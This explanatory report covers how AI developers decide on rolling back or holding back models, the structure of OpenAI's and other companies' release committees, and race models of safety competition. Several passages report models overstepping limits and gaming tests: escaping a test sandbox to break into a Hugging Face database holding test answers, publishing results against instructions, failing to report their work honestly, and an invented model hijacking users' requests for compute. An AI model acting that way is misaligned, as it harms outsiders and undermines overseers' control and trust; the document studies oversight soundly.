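# AI release decisions: how oversight committees weigh rolling back a model against losing ground to competitors

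## Rolling back, holding back and carrying on: the choice explained

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and compete closely, releasing new versions every few months. Sometimes a new model shows signs of danger, such as misleading its users or breaking into computer systems. Someone then has to decide what to do with it while rival companies keep working on theirs.

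A developer can roll back a model that people are already using, which means withdrawing it and returning them to an earlier version, called the fallback model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. If the model hasn't launched, the developer can hold it back, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in reporting its work to users. A developer can also choose a restricted release, to selected users only, or carry on and accept the risk. The decision often goes through a release committee, meaning any group inside a company or a government that reviews models and can advise on a release, delay it or stop it.

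### What a developer can undo at each stage

Developers first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for how well it does a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what happens to a model into three stages: research, where the company trains and tests it in closed-off environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, where it becomes available more broadly. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

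During research, stopping a model is mostly an engineering problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and cuts off output if the system itself goes down. A developer can also throw away a bad round of training and keep the earlier work. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. So OpenAI lost a launch and some training when it cancelled the release, but it kept the base model, which is the most reusable part.

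Rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done to others. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test the models were taking. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* also reports that another unreleased model posted benchmark results to the public site GitHub after OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new airplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers.

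The risk grows when employees start using the model, because they can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese news summary of OpenAI's policy. A faulty model could also leave errors in code that its successors depend on, and switching it off would not remove them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. It has since announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

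A developer can still shut down a model after releasing it to the public. OpenAI serves its public models from more centralised systems than its research jobs, and Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that those systems could already take a model down when necessary. By then, however, millions of people may use the model every day, and other companies have built products that depend on it.

### Open weights and the GPT-2 release

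All of this assumes that the developer has the only copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download and copy these open weights, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies because it has no access to them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

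A leak has the same effect. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After the leak, Stability AI no longer controlled the release schedule.

OpenAI had faced this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it worried people would misuse. It staged the release over nine months, publishing four sizes of the model, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed adding a neutral "staged release board" to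 choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not fear losing access if their findings were unflattering.

In August 2019, after releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that misuse of that version, or findings from a research partner, might still change its plan to release the largest one. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it published the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had by then shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and its own detector recognised only about 95% of the largest model's text, too little to rely on alone. But in a survey, the largest model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already in circulation, so releasing the largest model looked like a small further step.

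After each release in this series, OpenAI could still hold back the next size, but it could not roll back the model it had just released. Holding back was also becoming less effective, because other groups had since released larger language models and OpenAI conceded that a motivated actor could build a copy without any release.

### Deployment corrections

When the developer does keep control of the weights, it has more choices than leaving a model up or taking it down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the range. Their term covers any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and they sort these restrictions into five kinds:

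1. Limits on users. The developer bans particular people or groups, or cuts access to everyone outside an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour.
3. Limits on capabilities or features. The developer might filter dangerous outputs, shorten the amount of text the model can handle at once, or stop customers from retraining it.
4. Limits on use, for instance a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software.
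5. Shutdown, which runs from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power or destroying the model altogether.

In a rollback, the developer withdraws a model and provides a fallback model in its place, sometimes alongside other corrections. In one example, a company learns of evidence that somebody is using its model to design a new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running for a short list of customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everybody else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

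That response only works if the company has planned for it. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the company works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a response, arranges fallbacks with customers and settles who has the authority to act. In monitoring and analysis, it collects data on the running model and sorts real incidents from false alarms. Once it confirms an incident, it moves to execution, where it alerts the government or other developers, contains the damage and then tries to fix the cause. Banning the account in the example won't contain the damage if the user has already circulated the pathogen design. Finally, in recovery and follow-up, the company tests its repair, decides whether to bring the model back and investigates why its checks missed the problem.

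Authority to act matters most when time is short. In one invented scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests in the middle of the night to gain computing power. The chief executive and the head of information security are both asleep, so the leader of the security team on duty consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

O'Brien and colleagues expect real companies to find this much harder. A withdrawal breaks products that customers have built on the model, which hurts the developer's reputation. The developer loses revenue during the outage, and more afterwards if customers leave. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw the model. In some industries, a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths. These harms grow over time as more customers come to depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after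 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either, so neither case is much evidence of what would happen with a model that thousands of businesses have used for a year.

A cautious company bears the cost of withdrawing a model, while less cautious rivals pick up its customers. Openly available models may also catch up with the capability that caused the alarm, in which case the withdrawal only delays the risk. O'Brien and colleagues mostly suggest ways to make withdrawal cheaper: contracts that allow for it, credits for affected customers, and perhaps a shared insurance pool like those that shipowners use. These seem sensible, but only the insurance pool does much about customers who leave for good.

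### A threshold for rolling back

A simple rule makes it easier to see how these pressures act on a decision. Let p be the chance that the warning is real. Let H be the harm that the company would avoid by using the fallback model instead, if the warning is real. And let C be the cost of reverting, which the company pays whether the warning is real or not. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × H and rolling back costs C, so the company should roll back when

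p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C / H.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose H is $500 million and C is $30 million. The threshold is then 30/500, or 6%. If a rival would win over customers during the rollback, raising C to $80 million, the threshold rises to 16%. If C stays at $30 million but four fifths of the harm would fall on outsiders who never get compensation, the company counts only $100 million of harm, and its threshold is 30%.

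| Invented case | Harm the company counts | Cost of reverting | Roll back if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears all the harm | $500m | $30m | 6% |
| A rival gains customers | $500m | $80m | 16% |
| Company bears a fifth of the harm | $100m | $30m | 30% |
| Both pressures together | $100m | $80m | 80% |

If a warning has a 20% chance of being real, the company rolls back in the top two cases and carries on in the bottom two, although the model and the evidence are the same in every case. The uncounted harm affects the decision more than the rival does here. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would bring the figure in the bottom row back down to 16%, even with competition as fierce as before.

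Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If a company rolls back a model at a 6% chance of a real problem, about 94 in 100 rollbacks made right at that threshold will be false alarms. Each was the right decision given what the company knew, but customers will see repeated disruptions with no real problem behind them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore alerts.

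A committee may be able to make a cheaper correction instead of rolling the model back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an output filter would prevent 80% of the $500 million harm and cost $5 million. At p = 10%, the filter avoids $40 million of expected harm and gains $35 million after its cost. A full rollback avoids $50 million but costs $30 million, so it gains only $20 million. The rollback is better only when p is above 25%.

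Competitors can affect H as well as C. If customers respond to a rollback by switching to a competitor's model with the same flaw, the rollback prevents less harm. This is probably the most respectable argument for carrying on, but it needs evidence that the competitor's model is as dangerous.

The same arithmetic works for holding back, with C as the loss from delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company can overestimate how badly investors will react to caution.

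The rule works badly for some risks, such as the catastrophes that concern O'Brien and colleagues, which are on the scale of several million deaths and have no agreed dollar value. If H is $5 trillion and C is $30 million, the threshold falls to 0.0006%, so low that almost any speculation would justify a rollback. Developers have tried to get around this with safety frameworks, which are published rules on the safeguards each risk requires before they train or release a model. With a fixed limit, they don't have to put a dollar value on the disaster, although somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed the limit.

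No one knows p either. Two competent reviewers might estimate it at 2% and 20%, on either side of the threshold, and the model stays in use while more testing is done. A default rule can decide what happens in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring at OpenAI detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry on. Such a rule is much easier to accept for a single research job, where C is small, than for a product with millions of users.

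The fallback model may be dangerous too. H measures the difference between two models, so if the older one has the same flaw, H is close to zero and a rollback achieves almost nothing. In the night-time hijacking scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested whether that model could behave the same way. Its customers have no model during the tests, so C is higher than it would have been for a rollback.

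## How release committees are built and what they can stop

At large AI companies, the people who study a model's dangers usually cannot stop its release. The directors and executives who can stop it know the model mostly through staff reports. OpenAI has published more about this process than its rivals, so its decisions are the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

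OpenAI published its first design for release oversight in December 2023. A new Preparedness team would test models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, acting autonomously, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each model would get a risk score, from low to critical, that accounted for its safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and could keep developing it only at "high" or below. The team would send its reports to the company's leadership and a new Safety Advisory Group, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* reports that executives would make the decisions and the board could reverse them.

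OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this chain of command and fills in the steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. The group can also ask for deeper testing before it decides.
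3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the conditions of the release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

The group only advises. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without it and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair, for one-year terms that it can renew. A member who keeps recommending delays could therefore lose their seat within a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group.

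One advantage of OpenAI's design is that it makes one person responsible for the outcome. A group that had to agree might delay an urgent rollback as easily as a launch. The framework also has a fast track for emergencies, in which the chair works directly with leadership. But the person who decides is responsible for both revenue and risk, so all the pressures that raised the threshold in the invented example act on that person.

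The group's remit under this framework is also limited to "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other processes, so a model could be bad for its users in many ways without the group having to review it.

OpenAI has reorganized the staff who supply the group's evidence at least twice. In March 2025 the head of the Preparedness team stepped down, and the company spread the team's work across several others, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president in charge of both research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*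 (2026). It may well do that, but it also means that the people who report on a model's dangers now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

The written rules have not kept up with the models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity. By November OpenAI had also introduced evidence-based safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group's role in the company's stage-by-stage reviews is loosely worded, because determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

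OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It mostly refers readers to the 2025 framework for how deployment decisions work. Outside experts "may" give input, and the board's safety committee sees material changes to the document.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee now sits above the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was a member when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. The other members were three directors and five of the company's technical and policy experts. Altman was helping to review decisions that he was responsible for, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

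In September 2024, Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee and its powers grew. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, writes that the change seemed to be a response to worries about conflicts of interest. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had resigned earlier that year and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products".

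A year later the committee became part of a legal settlement of sorts. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position in some detail:

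- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- It can require safety measures up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information that the board receives.
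- On safety and security questions, the company's directors and the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

The last condition removes lost revenue from C, the cost of reverting in the threshold rule, but competition can still affect the decision. A director who believes OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could argue in good faith that falling behind them would also harm the mission, and the memorandum contains no answer to that argument.

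The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by lawyers at two groups that have criticized OpenAI's restructuring. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to reduce this overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board.

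Paul Christiano appears to be the second. The OpenAI Foundation says he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, and that he has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

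The public documents describe the committee's power over launches but do not mention recalling a model that people already use. The power to require "mitigation measures" probably covers a recall, because the committee receives reports on models after release and the board can order a change of course. It is also unclear what happens if the committee does nothing. An approval right suggests that the model waits, but Kolter described a weaker power to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, saying the committee can "request delays of model releases" until the company meets certain conditions. The contract would presumably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it.

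### Whether any committee has used its veto

In that 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

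The committee has used its power to delay releases, but Kolter did not name the models, and OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the delays or their length. No committee at a leading AI developer is publicly known to have refused a release that management insisted on. OpenAI presented its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own choice. According to thezvi, its head of safety systems explained the model's failings to the press, and Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of an earlier review board it shared with OpenAI, so the board had no chance to refuse that release.

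The absence of an open veto could mean that a committee is strong or that it is weak. If management expects a refusal, it may withdraw or fix a model before the committee meets, so a strong committee would never need to vote no. A weak committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. Kolter's account of delays without any pushback fits a strong committee a little better, though two requests is not many across all of OpenAI's releases.

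### What the committee gets to know

A committee can only act on dangers it hears about. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt the company's releases, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

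A decision about whether to stop a test might never reach the committee, as the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 illustrate. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious behavior by AI agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the break-in followed. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Nobody was proposing to launch a model at the time, so a committee that mainly reviews launches had no scheduled occasion to ask about them.

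Independent investigators can supply some of what a part-time committee lacks. After the break-in, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). At the start of October, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation.

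Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

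On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They wrote that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping its outside auditors.

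OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a longer statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, but did not say how because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

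Nobody outside the company can check either account. OpenAI may have found something serious that it would be unfair or unlawful to publish, and the researchers may be right that the stated reason was a pretext. Most outside commentators sided with the researchers, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but those commentators had no access to the investigation.

Some of the damage to the committee is the same in both cases. Employees who don't know what the three researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, so the cautious ones will talk less. If the researchers really were in touch with board members, the directors also lost a source of information that did not pass through management. OpenAI's 2025 framework does let any employee report a suspected violation or request a summary of the advisory group's recommendations. The committee would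 depend less on employees willing to take risks if it had a few staff of its own.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff tested a model and wrote up the results, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could release it. The officer makes sure that Anthropic follows the policy. In 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, who understands the models very well but also has a large financial interest in the company. The board had to approve changes to the policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore the commitments to pause that it weakened in version 3.0. The institute also credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and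 a commitment to third-party audits.

Anthropic announced its more unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of its directors. The number they elect was designed to grow to a majority of the board. Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was one of the first trustees.

The trust cannot stop a model directly. If the trustees objected to a release, they could try to persuade the board or replace directors, and a new board could then overrule the chief executive. That would take much longer than a typical launch, let alone an emergency rollback. The trust is therefore better placed to influence who runs Anthropic over several years than to affect an imminent decision about a model. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without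 the trustees' consent.

The other three companies described their arrangements in their February 2025 safety frameworks. At Google DeepMind, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Meta promised not to release any model it judged high risk and to stop developing any it judged critical risk. Its own senior staff make that judgment. None of the three companies described an outside body that could block a release.

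| Body | Members | Financial tie to the company | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior employees | Direct | Advises |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit directors | Through the nonprofit's stake | Can require a delay or halt |
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer (2024 policy) | Two executives | Direct | Decide |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | None | None directly, but elects directors |
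| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Senior employees | Direct | Review and approve responses |
| Microsoft's executive officers (2025) | Executives | Direct | Decide |
| Meta's senior staff (2025) | Executives and managers | Direct | Decide |

The companies differ less on evidence. Developers still do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026, so almost every body in the table relies on what employees choose to measure. None of these bodies routinely publishes its votes, and all of the frameworks cover launching a model in much more detail than withdrawing one.

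### Proposals for a better committee

Researchers had worked through many of these choices before most of the committees existed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, covers five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. The board's possible responsibilities include overseeing model releases, reviewing how the company manages risk and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. The paper lists options for each question, and the right choice on one depends on the others.

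OpenAI's committee has a strong legal structure because it sits outside the company that sells the models and its decisions seem to bind that company, but it is poorly resourced. Its voting rules are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether two worried members out of five could delay a launch or would be outvoted.

Binding power matters because companies sometimes ignore advice. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of Taser-armed drones. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The advisers got their way, but only by giving up their seats, so they could not use the same tactic again.

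Schuett has separately proposed that frontier AI developers set up an internal audit function, as banks and many other large companies do. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk controls work, and they report to the board instead of senior management. This would address the information problem more directly than adding another seat to the committee. Auditors could have told OpenAI's directors in June 2026 that a test was continuing despite suspicious behavior, if they had access to the research systems and knew what to look for.

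Not For Private Gain asks mostly for disclosure. The group wants OpenAI to publish the contract behind the approval right, explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and report when the committee delayed a model and what support the committee receives. Publishing every vote immediately might make members more guarded or expose security flaws. A summary six months later would avoid most of these problems and still let outsiders see whether the committee ever disagrees with management.

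### How financial ties affected a vote on Vioxx and Bextra

Medicine has better records of what happens when such a committee votes. In February 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a panel of 32 advisers whether the benefits of each of three painkillers linked to heart attacks and strokes justified selling it despite the risk. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx the previous September, so the panel was considering whether it should return to the market. Pfizer was still selling Bextra and Celebrex, and for Bextra the question was whether it should be withdrawn.

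The panel voted 31 to 1 in support of Celebrex and narrowly supported the other two drugs. Gardiner Harris and Alex Berenson then reported in The New York Times that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers, and recounted the votes without those ten.

| Question | All 32 advisers | Ten with industry ties | Other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep selling Bextra? | 17 yes, 13 no, 2 abstained | 9 yes, 1 no | 8 yes, 12 no, 2 abstained |
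| Allow Vioxx back? | 17 yes, 15 no | 9 yes, 1 no | 8 yes, 14 no |

Without the advisers who had ties, both results would have gone the other way. Those advisers cast 90% of their votes in favor of each drug, while the others cast 40% of theirs in favor of Bextra and 36% in favor of Vioxx.

This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Companies hire consultants who know their drugs and may already think well of them, so the ten might have voted the same way without the fees. The case is also unusual. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the majority at any meeting they examined, although it would often have made the margin less favorable to the drug. Financial ties seem to matter most when a vote is close. Votes on whether to roll back a model are likely to be close,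 because companies don't need a committee to withdraw an obviously disastrous model.

The comparison with AI has limits. The FDA's advisers had large clinical trials that compared heart attacks in patients who did and did not take the drugs. AI committees often have to judge harms that haven't happened yet, using tests that a model may recognize as tests. The drug panel also had no reason to worry that a less careful company would gain a lasting technical lead while Bextra was off the market, so competition probably puts more pressure on an AI committee than these figures suggest. Most bodies in the earlier table also consist entirely of people the developer pays.

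The FDA was not bound by the panel's majority vote and asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra that April. Pfizer complied, and Vioxx never returned to the market. The FDA could overrule its advisers in favor of caution because it was not selling the drugs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, advises a chief executive whose company is selling the model. If the board's committee split 3 to 2 on whether to stop him, reporters would not have access to the votes to recount them.

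## What happens to safety rules when a rival moves ahead

Release committees work from written rules, and several developers' rules include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. The argument for such a clause is that a careful company can't protect anyone if it falls far behind. The worry is that each company will use another's carelessness as an excuse to relax its own safeguards. Researchers were studying this problem with simple mathematical models a decade before the first safety frameworks appeared.

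### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

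A team's enmity, e, is how much it minds a rival winning. The team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a lead of Δ and chooses a safety level s. The follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so racing is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The follower therefore gives up when

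s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ / e), or to full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

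Now suppose that the leader rolls back a model and the lost time uses up half its lead.

| Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster | After losing half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

A developer with a large lead can absorb the rollback, as in the bottom row. The biggest loss comes in the row above, where the lead was only just large enough for full safety. In practice, leads between American developers are usually a few months. Their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a 12-week lead.

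The table includes the time lost to a rollback but not the harm the rollback prevents. It supports the fairly narrow argument that a developer who loses time today will take fewer precautions with a more powerful model later. An executive who uses this argument to keep a faulty model running is predicting that their own company will take fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has an added reason to cut precautions. When enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster with two teams is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

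### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not estimates for the AI industry, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and no regulator. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and a company in second place can still earn billions of dollars. A company that loses a month to a rollback can make it up in the next release.

Safety is also only a disadvantage in the model, because no customer chooses a team for being careful. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued roughly the opposite in September 2026. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French news report, he said developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but it's much less convincing for an AI model that breaks into someone else's computers while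 doing its customer's work very well.

The table above also leaves out the effect of delay on safety research, which takes time and needs capable models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They then know less about safety at every level of capability. A delay can therefore improve a developer's later models as well as protect people from the current one.

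Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe slows a race down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. In a simplified version, let V be the prize for going first, q the chance of a catastrophe and D the damage to everyone. Going first is worth V − qD and letting the rival go first is worth −qD, so going first is better by V, whatever the size of D. This result holds only if the rival will go ahead anyway and is just as dangerous. In the 2013 model, the follower sometimes gives up because the leader is taking more precautions than the follower could.

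Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two companies that choose how quickly to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time. In the model, companies can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. They also have more trouble keeping to a slower pace if they can hide what their AI systems can do. This is compatible with the 2013 result on information, though it looks like the reverse. A company that sees a rival close behind is tempted to cut corners when there is no agreement, but once there is one, each company needs to see that the others are keeping it.

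A third model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, allows for a race between unequal players. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes its four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower rushes to catch up. Executives fear the last outcome when they consider a rollback. In this model, it ends when the follower takes the harm a catastrophe would cause more seriously. Taking away the follower's computer chips doesn't end it. A developer that rolls back an AI model might therefore gain more by showing rivals what went wrong than by keeping the details secret.

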